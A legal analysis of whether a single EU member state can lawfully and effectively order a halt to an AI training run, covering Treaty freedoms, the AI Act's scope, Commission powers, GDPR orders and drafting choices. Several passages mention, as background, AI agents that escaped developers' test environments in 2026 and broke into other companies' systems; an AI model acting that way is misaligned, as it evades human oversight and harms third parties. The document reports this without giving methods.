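# Can one EU member state halt AI training alone? The internal market rules that stand in the way

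## What a national halt order is and which EU rules it meets

A halt order is a binding measure by which a national government forbids or suspends an AI training run. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, and it lasts weeks or months on many chips. The order takes effect before there is a product that anyone could buy, download or use. Most product law applies later, when an authority inspects goods that are on sale or about to be, and withdraws those that fail.

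An EU government that wants to issue a halt order must comply with internal market rules that do not bind countries such as Japan or Brazil. The EU's 27 member states have agreed by treaty, mainly the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), to maintain an internal market where goods, services, people and capital move freely across national borders. A member state may still prohibit activities on its own territory, but if a prohibition hinders cross-border business, the state has to justify it under EU law. A court can set the prohibition aside if the justification fails.

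### The running example

A developer with its registered office in State A, an EU member state, is training a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, in a data centre there. The developer rents the chips from the data centre's operator and sells access to its earlier models to customers in a dozen other EU countries. It also has computing capacity in State B, another member state, whose government does not object to the training. The government of State A believes that the training is dangerous, or that the finished model would be, and orders the developer to stop. The EU has made no decision about the training.

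Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a set of files that stores the partly trained model so that training can resume on other machines. This makes a halted run easier to move than a closed factory, whose machines must be dismantled and transported. If the developer has suitable chips in State B, it can copy the files there and continue from the last checkpoint, losing only the work done since.

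### How EU law reaches the order

Two of the Treaty freedoms matter most here. Freedom of establishment, in Article 49 TFEU, is the right to set up and run a business, branch or subsidiary in another member state. Freedom to provide services, in Article 56, is the right to sell services across an internal EU border and, as the Court of Justice of the EU reads it, to buy them. If the developer opens a subsidiary with its own data centre in State B, it uses freedom of establishment. If it stays in State A and rents chips in State B remotely, it is buying a service, so Article 56 applies. Article 56 also covers selling model access to a hospital in a third member state.

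These rights matter more because private parties can enforce them, not only the European Commission. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), the Court of Justice held that a treaty provision can give private parties rights that national courts must protect, a principle known as direct effect. In 1974 the Court recognised direct effect for both establishment and services. *Costa v ENEL* (1964) added the principle of primacy, under which EU law prevails over conflicting national law. Under *Simmenthal* (1978), any national court, however junior, must refuse to apply the conflicting national rule, without waiting for parliament or a constitutional court to repeal it.

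The developer can therefore go to an ordinary court in State A and rely on Articles 49 and 56 against its own government. The order faces the same test whatever form of national law it takes, so an act of parliament is no safer than a minister's decree. Some constitutional courts, including Germany's, accept primacy only within limits, but a government that relies on that exception is very unlikely to succeed. Primacy also covers EU legislation, so State A has to check its order against both the Treaty and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

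When a national measure affects the freedoms, a court first asks whether it restricts them. If it does not, the state wins. Otherwise, the court asks whether the state has a recognised ground for the restriction, and then whether the measure is proportionate. The state loses if it fails either test.

A restriction is a national measure that prohibits, impedes or makes less attractive the use of one of the freedoms. This definition goes back to a line of cases that includes *Gebhard* (1995), and it can cover even a rule that treats locals and foreigners alike. State A's only real argument at this point is that the freedoms do not apply to a situation confined in all respects to a single member state, as the Court repeated in *Ullens de Schooten* (2016). A developer with a local data centre, local customers and no plans abroad would therefore struggle to invoke the freedoms.

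The developer in the example is not in that position, because it has customers in other countries waiting for the new model and wants to use capacity in State B. The data-centre operator may also have a foreign owner or foreign clients. State A could argue that these links are incidental because the order concerns only what happens in one building. That argument might succeed if the order is very narrow, but the drafter should not rely on it and should assume that the court will find a restriction.

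Articles 49 and 56 protect companies formed under the law of a member state and based in the EU, even if they are foreign-owned. An American parent company cannot rely on these articles directly, but its subsidiary in State A can.

The court then looks for a ground that could justify the order. Article 52 TFEU lists public policy, public security and public health, and Article 62 extends the list to services. Each ground is a derogation, which permits a member state to restrict a freedom it would otherwise have to respect. The Court has also accepted other reasons of general interest, such as consumer protection, for measures that do not discriminate by nationality. It does not accept purely economic aims, so State A could not halt the run to give a domestic rival time to catch up. Public security is the natural ground for a halt order, and State A would have to support it with evidence about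 this run.

The last requirement is proportionality, which means that the measure must be suited to its aim and go no further than the aim requires. In the example, the developer's lawyers would ask why the government did not try an inspection, a condition on how the company stores the model, or a thirty-day pause. State A has to answer, because a state that imposes a restriction bears the burden of justifying it. Article 347 TFEU, a rarely used provision for war and grave internal disturbances, falls outside this ordinary sequence.

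### An unlawful order and a useless one

State A can fail in two ways. A court may set the order aside as unlawful, after which the run resumes in the original data centre. Or the order may survive every challenge but achieve little, because the developer has moved the checkpoint to State B and finished the model there.

A national halt order can fail in court or fail to stop the training, and neither failure implies the other. A developer with no spare chips anywhere could not escape the order by moving, but it might well win in court. A ministry with strong evidence of the danger might win in court and still find out two months later that the model is complete. Anyone judging a draft order therefore has to ask separately whether it would survive a legal challenge and whether it would stop the training.

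The two are connected, though, mostly to the government's disadvantage. Proportionality requires a measure to be suited to its aim, and the developer will argue that an order it can avoid by copying files elsewhere fails that test. State A has two decent replies. First, delay is useful if other governments use the time to act. Second, if the danger lies in the run itself, for instance because a model might break out of its test environment into local networks during training, then getting it off local machines may achieve part of the aim even if training continues elsewhere, although a network connection from State B would still worry the ministry. Both replies are much weaker if the stated aim is to prevent the model from ever existing.

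The order could close this gap, at least on paper, by also forbidding the developer to move the checkpoint or use its capacity in State B. But an order about one data centre would then become an open ban on doing business in another member state, which is a freedom that Articles 49 and 56 protect. Making an order harder to evade therefore usually makes it harder to defend, and the drafter has to decide fairly early whether evasion or a successful legal challenge would be worse.

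### Where governments stood in autumn 2026

State A would be acting against the political trend in Europe. In the autumn of 2026 European governments talked about AI risk more than ever before, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control and broken into other companies' systems. Yet none of the governments described below asked for the power to halt training unilaterally, and the statements and news reports mention no halt order by any member state, in force or in draft. This does not prove that no such order exists, since a government acting on security grounds may prefer not to announce it.

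Germany came closest to rejecting a halt outright. In mid-September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI firms to slow down. A spokesperson for the German digital ministry responded on 14 September in remarks to Reuters, quoted in PYMNTS's *Germany Says Europe Can’t Afford to Slow AI Development* (2026): "We do not consider halting development to be a viable option for Europe." The spokesperson also called AI systems that escape test environments and enter other systems on their own "an entirely new threat scenario" that needs a new policy response. But Berlin wanted an international response that included both the United States and China, and was raising the matter in the G7.

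A week later, a group of leaders published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories include the leaders of eight member states (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain) and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the Commission. They wanted mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, shared reporting of serious incidents, and perhaps an international institution that could set standards and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. They did not call for a halt.

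State A could still make some use of that text. Eight member states and the head of the Commission have endorsed its statement that frontier AI "poses serious risks to safety and security" if not properly managed, so a government's worry is hard to dismiss as eccentric. The text would not be enough to win a case by itself, because it concerns the technology in general and State A has to show that one particular training run is dangerous.

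Finland and Estonia went further in a joint letter in November, which the Greek news site ot.gr describes based on Politico's reporting. They asked for EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents and for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. They also asked for investment in European frontier models, so they wanted more AI training in Europe too.

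If State A, like Estonia, has been slow to set up national supervision under the AI Act, it may not yet have an AI supervisor to prepare or enforce its order. The Commission criticised Estonia for this delay. According to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*, the justice and digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, replied that the changes were on their way but that a central EU authority would be the better solution.

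Hungary made the most concrete proposals. In an informal paper circulated in October, it suggested a network of national contact points for cases in which a company loses control of its model, and a pool of independent evaluators whom governments would select and security-clear in advance, according to ot.gr. The contact points can pass on warnings but cannot stop a training run.

Another Hungarian proposal, for a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, would come much nearer to a halt power. The science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted it in Brussels on 1 December, when the member states' telecoms ministers met. According to Bede's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the team could join in while a company is still developing and testing a model, assess the risks, and if necessary slow or stop the development of models it judges dangerous. Tanács added that Europe would be far more effective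 acting together than country by country. The one proposal that includes stopping development would therefore give the task to a European body, which was still only proposed in December.

In between, EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for the first EU summit devoted to AI. The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* had announced it as an occasion for open discussion and strategic reflection, and nobody expected a major decision, according to the AFP report on Boursorama (2026). The leaders heard Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned of AI's dangers, and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, who urged them to invest more. Much of what they said afterwards was closer to Mensch's view. Von der Leyen wanted faster adoption of AI and said Europe's technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion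 in investment.

The Romanian president, Nicușor Dan, described the dilemma as how to regulate for safety without holding Europe back in a very intense economic race. Cotidianul's *Consiliul European informal de la Dublin* reported his remarks under a headline that described the day as discussions without decisions. The leaders agreed to take up AI again on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

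By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also covers an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow these requests, if necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. At the ministers' meeting on 1 December, the Greek minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, wanted the Commission's AI Office to be able to check companies' safeguards itself, using the computing power of Europe's publicly supported "AI factories", as newsit.gr's *Παπαστεργίου* reported.

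State A is therefore rather isolated. It can point to widespread concern and truthfully say that the EU has not yet built the response that several of its members want, but it cannot count on a neighbour to copy its order. If State B's government shares the German ministry's view, it will see no reason to turn the developer away.

### A government that did act alone

In June 2026 the United States issued an export control order, on national security grounds, that barred people who are not US citizens from Anthropic's powerful new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order forced Anthropic to shut down both models worldwide almost at once. Talks about restoring access were under way when The Decoder published *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Several European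 researchers saw the episode as a warning about dependence on American technology.

The order concerned access to finished models, so it is no precedent for stopping a training run. But it shows how much a single government can achieve when it has firm authority over the company. The US government addressed the order to a developer based in the United States, and users everywhere lost access to the two models.

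Like the United States, State A has the developer within its borders and can threaten it with fines or worse. But the United States did not have to justify itself to the EU under internal market law, and a European customer cut off from Fable 5 could not invoke Article 56 TFEU in an American court. State A's developer can invoke it in State A's courts while its engineers prepare the machines in State B.

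## Checking what EU legislation leaves to a national government

State A's lawyers should start with EU legislation, before drafting any argument about public security. On some matters EU legislation is so complete that member states may no longer add their own rules, which lawyers call exhaustive harmonisation. A court then tests a national measure against that legislation alone, and the state can't rely on the Treaty grounds for restricting a freedom, so a ministry with excellent evidence of danger could lose without any judge weighing that evidence.

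The usual authority is *DaimlerChrysler* (C-324/99), a dispute about industrial waste. The German state of Baden-Württemberg had required companies by decree to offer their special waste to an incinerator in Hamburg, but DaimlerChrysler wanted to burn its waste more cheaply abroad. The Court of Justice's *Press Release No 69/01* (2001) explains that an EU regulation had already harmonised the rules on waste shipments, so the judges assessed the decree against that regulation rather than the Treaty articles on free movement of goods. The regulation contained a closed list of reasons for objecting to a shipment, which did not include Baden-Württemberg's condition that disposal abroad meet German environmental standards.

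The Court also ruled out any national procedure that companies had to complete before the EU one. But it accepted that the EU rules' principle of self-sufficiency in waste disposal could in theory justify making companies offer their waste to a local body. A member state can therefore still act where the legislation allows it to.

The Court applies the same approach to establishment and services. If the AI Act governs training as completely as that regulation governed waste shipments, State A needs a provision in the Act that authorises its order. If the Act does not regulate training, Articles 49 and 56 TFEU apply as usual, and State A may invoke public security to justify the order.

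### The text after the 2026 amendments

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes, including later deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, new prohibited practices, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. None of these changes gives a national authority power over training, and the last moves power towards the Commission.

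In the marked-up version in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act still applies to providers who place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. (A "provider" under the Act is the developer who markets a model or system under its own name.) Articles 2(3), 2(8), 88 and 93 also matter for a halt order. The drafter should compare their 2024 wording with the amended text before citing them, because a developer could easily challenge an order that quotes a superseded paragraph.

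### The developer's case: the Act already covers training

The developer will first cite recital 1, one of the numbered reasons at the head of the Act. There the legislators wrote that the Act prevents member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use" of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to, and a halt order restricts development. They gave their motive in recital 3. Some member states had begun to explore their own AI rules, and the legislators feared that diverging rules would fragment the market.

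Several legal scholars read the Act this way. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as product safety law that stops member states from imposing national restrictions on AI unless the Act explicitly permits them. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, goes further and argues that EU law now "occupies the field" on questions of AI safety. He treats the duties of providers as both a minimum and a maximum, so a member state cannot add to them. However, his argument concerns providers of high-risk AI systems and deliberately excludes general-purpose models.

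For those models, the developer can rely on Chapter V of the Act. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce that chapter, and national authorities may only ask it to act. Some of the chapter's duties start before there is a product. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the provider learns that it will, so this duty can arise during training.

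Article 55 obliges providers of such models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from a model's development. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to public security. The developer can therefore argue that EU legislators gave the Commission responsibility for the kind of danger State A fears.

Recital 9 is unlikely to help State A much. It preserves national laws that limit the use of AI systems to serve public interests other than those of the Act. Its examples are labour law and the protection of minors, in so far as those laws are not specific to AI. A halt order is specific to AI and aims at a risk that the Act itself addresses.

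### State A's case: development before marketing lies outside it

State A has a much better answer in Article 2(8), which says that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The only exception is testing in real-world conditions. A training run that produces a new model is plainly development activity.

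The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) fits with this, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A half-trained model is therefore not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act, and Chapter V regulates only general-purpose AI models. On this view, Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce rules that do not yet apply to the training run.

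Recital 1 cannot fill the gap. The Court held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from an EU act's provisions, and in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) that a recital cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to the wording of those provisions. Recital 1 also refers to AI systems, and under recital 97 a model is a component of a system and not a system on its own. A developer who relies on recital 1 is therefore asking a court to extend it from systems to models and to apply it to something outside the Act's scope.

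The Treaties also support State A. Member states share competence over the internal market with the EU and lose it only to the extent that the EU has acted. Under Protocol No 25 to the Treaties, when the EU legislates in an area, it takes over only the elements that its act governs. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, quotes a similar statement by Advocate General Szpunar in the *Airbnb Ireland* case that a regulation does not block national rules outside its scope.

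Burelli, who was examining Italy's AI bill, did not think this principle would help Italy, because the Act applies to all sectors except those it expressly excludes. It does not exclude hospitals or courts, but it does exclude pre-market development, so State A has a stronger case than Italy did.

Some doubt also remains about how fully the Act harmonises national rules, even within its scope. Burelli draws on another scholar's observation that the legislators seem to have moved past the strict division between minimum and maximum harmonisation, and concludes that the Act is not quite either. Marusvić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, sees it as "reflexive" lawmaking, which relies more on guidelines, codes and local authorities than on one complete set of rules. These observations help State A, but they are general enough that a court could accept them and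 still find that Chapter V leaves no room for national rules on the models it covers.

The developer can also argue, without relying on the recital, that a ban on training breaches the duty of sincere cooperation. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires member states to refrain from measures that jeopardise the EU's objectives. A model that never finishes training never reaches the market, so a ban at that stage defeats the free movement that the Act provides for later. This argument has some force against a general ban on training large models, which would close a whole market, but less against an order about one run, particularly if State A can show that the order doesn't affect the developer's other models.

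### The national security clause

Article 2(3) looks even more useful to State A, because under it the Act does not affect the member states' competences concerning national security. It echoes Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

But the clause does not let a government escape EU law just by labelling its order a national security measure. Governments made a similar argument in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telecoms companies that had to retain their customers' data. The Court answered that a state does not escape EU law merely because it acts to protect national security. The directive in that case excluded state activities in the field of security, but the Court held that it still covered national rules requiring private companies to process data.

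A halt order also imposes an obligation on a private company. State A can point out that Article 2(3) refers to the "competences" of member states, whereas the directive referred to "activities", but resting the order on this clause alone would still be unwise. The same Article exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, which excludes a commercial model for customers in a dozen countries.

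For a new model that nobody has yet marketed, State A has the stronger argument under the AI Act, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) rests on binding articles, while the developer's best quotation comes from a recital. State A would have a good case in court on this point, but not a safe one. Even if it won, its order would still restrict the Treaty freedoms and need a justification.

### The Commission's guidelines and the start of a model's life

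The European Commission would probably side with the developer on at least part of this. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) restate the Commission's exclusive competence to enforce Chapter V. They also state, as quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, that the Commission considers a model's life cycle "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run". Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of general data. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards belongs to the same life cycle.

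The law firm Freshfields points out that recitals 114 and 115 require providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks and keep the models secure throughout their life cycle. If the life cycle starts with pre-training, those duties seem to apply during the training run, so State A's order would intrude on a matter the Act regulates.

The guidelines permit a narrower interpretation, under which a developer that markets a model must be able to show that it managed the risks from the first day of pre-training. A careful developer must therefore start early, but the duty becomes enforceable only when the model reaches the market. This interpretation is consistent with Article 2(8) and supported by recital 97, under which the exclusion of development work does not release a provider from complying once it markets the model. But the developer will quote another sentence of the same recital, that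 models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

The guidelines cannot settle the point. The European Commission acknowledges in the text that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also repeat the definition in Article 3(63), including its exclusion for pre-market development, and the sentence on the life cycle cannot remove that exclusion. State A should still take the guidelines seriously, because the Commission bases its enforcement on them and could bring State A before the Court.

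Article 2(8) applies in full if the developer is training a new model from scratch. If the developer is improving a model that is already on sale, the guidelines treat the work as part of the life of a marketed model, and State A can no longer say that the model is still in development. The line may be blurred in practice, since developers often build a new release on an older one. Before it issues the order, State A should find out which kind of training run this is and put the evidence in the file.

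Some practitioners interpret the Act's scope as State A would. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, examined the Act in 2026 after AI agents had escaped their test environments. In his view, it generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before release, so it may not apply to incidents in a developer's own test environment. He presents this as a weakness in EU protection, but for State A it's a gap that a national order could fill.

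### What happened to Italy's AI bill

The Italian government presented an AI bill in spring 2024 and notified it to the Commission on 2 August, under an EU procedure for draft technical rules. This gave the Commission an early chance to react to national AI rules. It replied in early November with a detailed opinion, a formal warning that a draft may conflict with EU law. A state that ignores such an opinion risks infringement proceedings (Agrati, 2025, *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*).

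Burelli and Agrati, who both work from an Italian parliamentary record of the opinion, write that it targeted two parts of the bill. The first was a set of labelling duties for AI-generated content. The Act already requires providers to make such content detectable, but the bill was more detailed and required, for instance, a visible mark with the letters "IA" at the beginning and end of a broadcast. The second was an instruction to steer public buyers of AI towards suppliers that kept critical data in data centres in Italy.

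Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* reports much wider criticism, including of the bill's definition of AI models, its duties to inform patients, and its limits on low-risk AI in the professions. The law firm also took the opinion as a warning to other member states. Burelli, by contrast, thought the definition of AI models had not been challenged because it was not a technical rule. In both accounts, the Commission objected where Italy had legislated on something the Act already covered, or had favoured its own territory.

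The Italian Senate then deleted the article on labelling and softened the preference for national data centres, so that buyers "may" favour them. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the final law, in force since October 2025, contains a clause against adding to the obligations in EU law. The government of a large member state gave way on broadcast labels, which suggests that the Commission might also oppose something as drastic as a halt order.

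The precedent does not test Article 2(8), because the reported objections did not concern a ban on training or any other rule on pre-market development. After the opinion, the Senate added an article that empowers the Italian government to legislate on data, algorithms and mathematical methods for training AI systems. This shows only that one parliament believed it had some freedom to legislate in this area.

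The Italian case is mainly useful to State A as a guide to drafting its order. An order that lets the run resume once the developer has evaluated the model, documented it and mitigated systemic risks would duplicate the duties in Chapter V and put a national authority in charge of them. The Commission refused to accept something close to this from Italy. An order that identifies a danger on State A's territory and stops the activity causing it is easier to distinguish from the Act's requirements.

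### Whether the Commission could stop the run itself

If the developer is right that the Act covers training, State A's proper course is to ask the Commission to intervene. Article 93 contains the Commission's strongest powers over general-purpose models, available since 2 August 2026. It may request a provider to:

- comply with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as documentation and copyright policy;
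- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with these requests up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Market restrictions cannot stop a training run in progress, because there is no model on the market to withdraw, and documentation duties cannot stop one either. The remaining option is to require mitigation. Article 93 does not list the permitted measures, and a pause in training could be one. But this power depends on an evaluation of a general-purpose AI model, and the definition excludes a model still in development. The Commission could try to overcome this by relying on its own view of the model life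 cycle. It would have a fair chance if the developer is retraining a model already on the market, but a much weaker one if the model is new.

The Commission can also work informally with a provider through the "structured dialogue" in Article 93, after which it can make the provider's commitments binding. A provider that sells in a dozen EU countries has good commercial reasons to cooperate and might agree to a pause that the Commission could not have imposed.

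The doubt about Article 93 helps State A in court. If the Act governed training exhaustively, the EU would have deprived every member state of the power to stop a dangerous training run without clearly giving that power to anyone else. Judges may hesitate to conclude that the legislators intended this. The developer will answer that the gap was deliberate because, according to recital 25, the Act excludes research and development in order to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. But that recital explains why the Act's own duties don't apply. It doesn't exempt a developer from all other law during training, and Article 2(8) itself requires development work to comply with applicable EU law.

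Before State A issues the order, its market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, can ask the Commission under Article 88(2) to use its powers. The request takes little effort, and if the Commission acts, State A may not need an order of its own. If the Commission replies that it has no power over a training run in progress, State A can show that reply to the court. The request should state that State A does not accept that Chapter V applies, or the developer will present the request as an admission that it does.

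### Why Article 114 offers little

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws to support the internal market. Paragraphs 4 to 10 of that Article contain exceptions for member states that want stricter rules than the harmonised ones. State A would need these exceptions only if it had already failed to show that its halt falls outside the Act's scope, and they were written for other problems.

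Paragraph 4 lets a state maintain national provisions on grounds that include public security. But the provisions must have existed when the EU adopted its measure in 2024, so a new halt order would not qualify. State A could use this paragraph only if an older statute already gave it the power to order a halt, and it would still have to notify the Commission and explain why it was keeping that statute.

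New provisions fall under paragraph 5, which is far stricter. The state needs new scientific evidence relating to the protection of the environment or the working environment, and the problem must be specific to that state and have arisen after the EU legislated. Public security is not a permitted ground. State A could try to argue that the run endangers the data centre's staff, although its fear concerns the whole population. It would also have to explain why the danger is specific to State A when the same model could run anywhere.

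Upper Austria's attempt to ban genetically modified organisms shows how hard these conditions are to meet. The Commission refused Austria's request in 2003, partly because the region's small farms and organic agriculture did not amount to a specific problem, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2007.

Time is a further obstacle. Under paragraph 6, the Commission has six months to decide, and it can take up to six more if the matter is complex and there is no danger to human health. In *Kortas* (1999), which concerned an earlier version of these rules, the Court held that a state may not apply its stricter provisions until the Commission has approved them. If the Commission takes the full six months, a three-month training run would finish before the state could halt it.

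Paragraph 7 requires the Commission to consider adapting the EU measure when it approves an exception, and paragraph 8 concerns public health problems that a state brings to its attention. Neither authorises a state to act. Paragraph 9 is a risk to State A because it lets the Commission or another member state go straight to the Court if it believes a government is misusing these exceptions.

Paragraph 10 is the most relevant to an emergency. Under it, harmonising legislation should, in appropriate cases, include a safeguard clause that lets member states take provisional measures, subject to EU control. The AI Act has such a procedure for AI systems, but its Chapter V has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

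### What a market surveillance authority can do

The safeguard procedure for AI systems begins with Article 79. If a national market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system on its market. Other authorities and the Commission can then object.

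An AI system is a usable product built around a model, such as a chatbot or an agent that writes code. A training run is a process, so Article 79 does not cover it directly. Under the definitions that accompany artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 1*, a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU for its intended purpose. If the developer's engineers already use an early version of the model as a coding assistant, State A's authority could argue that the assistant is in service and that Article 79 covers it. An order against the assistant might remove one source of danger, but training would continue.

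Even that is uncertain. The procedure depends largely on breaches of the Act's requirements, and the Omnibus has postponed many of those requirements for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Article 75 already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and the developer's coding assistant is one of these. According to the Bulgarian legal site netlaw.bg, the 2026 amendments also give it exclusive competence over certain systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Gill-Pedro expects the Court to treat Article 79 as an exception to free movement and interpret it strictly, so State A would carry the burden of proof here too.

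### Data protection orders and the Grok case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives national authorities a more direct way to interfere with training. Text collected from the internet is full of names, opinions and biographical details, so a developer that trains a model on it processes personal data and needs a legal basis. Under Article 58(2), a data protection authority can order a company to bring its processing into line with the law, erase data, or stop processing temporarily or permanently.

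Unlike a halt order, this power can bind a company across the EU. When a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead, and in the example that would normally be State A's. Under Article 60, the company must comply with the lead authority's final decision in all its EU establishments, so moving the checkpoint to State B would not free the developer from it. The procedure takes time because the lead authority has to send a draft to its counterparts, who have four weeks to object. Unresolved disputes go to the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together.

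In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 lets an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights skip the ordinary cooperation procedure and adopt provisional measures at once. These last up to three months and apply only on the authority's own territory, but it can then ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. Norway, which applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, used both powers in 2023. Its authority temporarily banned Meta's behavioural advertising in July, and at the end of October the Board extended the ban to the whole area.

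The closest example to a halt order comes from Ireland. The social network X had been using public posts by its European users to train Grok, an AI model made by its sister company xAI. In early August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for X, applied to the High Court in Dublin for an order to suspend the practice. For the first time as a lead authority, it used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights.

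At the hearing on 8 August, days after the national regulator went to court, X undertook to suspend its use of certain personal data for AI training. The undertaking covered data from the public posts of EU and EEA users that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. On 4 September X agreed to observe the undertaking permanently, and the court struck out the case.

X gave up only one set of posts, however, and Grok's development continued. xAI released a test version of Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after the hearing. Because X settled, the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful or whether the regulator could have forced X to stop. The Irish Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board for general guidance, and in April 2025 the Commission opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok.

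State A would face the same limits. Its ministers also could not instruct the data protection authority to issue an order, because the GDPR makes such authorities independent. The authority would need its own grounds in data protection law, which do not include the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. The developer might resolve the problem by removing the disputed data or by defending its legal basis for using it. Meta successfully defended its legal basis in May 2025, when the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer association's request to stop it from training on public posts. After a summary examination, the court accepted that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests.

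## Choosing whom and what the order covers

If the AI Act leaves room for a national order, State A still has to decide whom the order binds and what they must stop doing. That choice determines which Treaty freedoms the developer can invoke. A ministry has three main options.

Version 1 is a general ban. A statute or decree forbids anyone to carry out training runs above a set amount of computation on State A's territory. It binds the developer in the running example, companies the ministry has never heard of, and companies that arrive later.

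In version 2, a minister or authority orders the developer, and preferably the data-centre operator too, to stop a particular training run in a particular building. The rest of their business can continue.

Version 3 is an order against a company. It forbids an AI company established in State A from training AI anywhere. State A can issue the order because the company has its registered office there, even if all the chips are in another country.

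A threshold in Version 1 works only if the law states how to count a training run that uses data centres in two countries. If the law counts only the computation in State A, the developer can do part of the work in State B and stay below the limit. State A could adopt the AI Act's existing figure of 10²⁵ operations, but that would support the developer's argument that State A is regulating general-purpose models a second time.

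Version 2 has to identify the run by something the developer can't easily change. A project name isn't enough, because the developer can rename the project and resume from the last checkpoint in the same building. The order should therefore also cover any training in State A that starts from that checkpoint.

### Which freedoms each version affects

The European Court of Justice drew the line between establishment and services in *Gebhard v Consiglio dell'Ordine degli Avvocati e Procuratori di Milano* (1995). Reinhard Gebhard, a German lawyer, had worked in Milan since 1978 and opened his own chambers there in 1989. The Milan bar suspended him for six months for practising there permanently under the Italian title *avvocato*. The Court held that a person who takes part in another member state's economy on a stable and continuous basis is established there. Someone who works there temporarily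 provides services, and may keep an office for that purpose. Courts distinguish the two by how long, how regularly and how continuously the person works there.

A French company that owns a laboratory or data centre in State A is therefore using its freedom of establishment. An Estonian developer that rents chips in State A for a single three-month run is buying a service across a border, and the data-centre operator is selling one.

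Version 1 affects both freedoms. It discourages laboratories from other member states from opening a training site in State A, and it prevents local data centres from selling large amounts of computation to foreign clients. In *Gambelli* (2003), Italian agents had forwarded bets over the internet to a bookmaker in Liverpool. The European Court of Justice likewise found that Italy's ban on taking bets without a licence restricted both establishment and services.

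Under Version 2, the order affects freedom of establishment if the operator or the developer belongs to a company from another member state. If the two are based in different member states, it affects the computing service between them. Wherever they are based, it delays a model that the developer wants to sell abroad. Version 3 interferes with the company's right to leave for another member state, whether it would open a data centre or rent chips there.

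The rules on capital and goods matter less. Free movement of capital, in Article 63 TFEU, also covers investors from outside the EU, so an American owner might try to invoke it. But the Court looks at which freedom a measure mainly concerns. In *Fidium Finanz* (2006), it examined a German licence requirement for lenders under the rules on services, so a Swiss lender could not rely on the rules on capital. A halt order mainly concerns training, and the investors' losses are a consequence of halting it.

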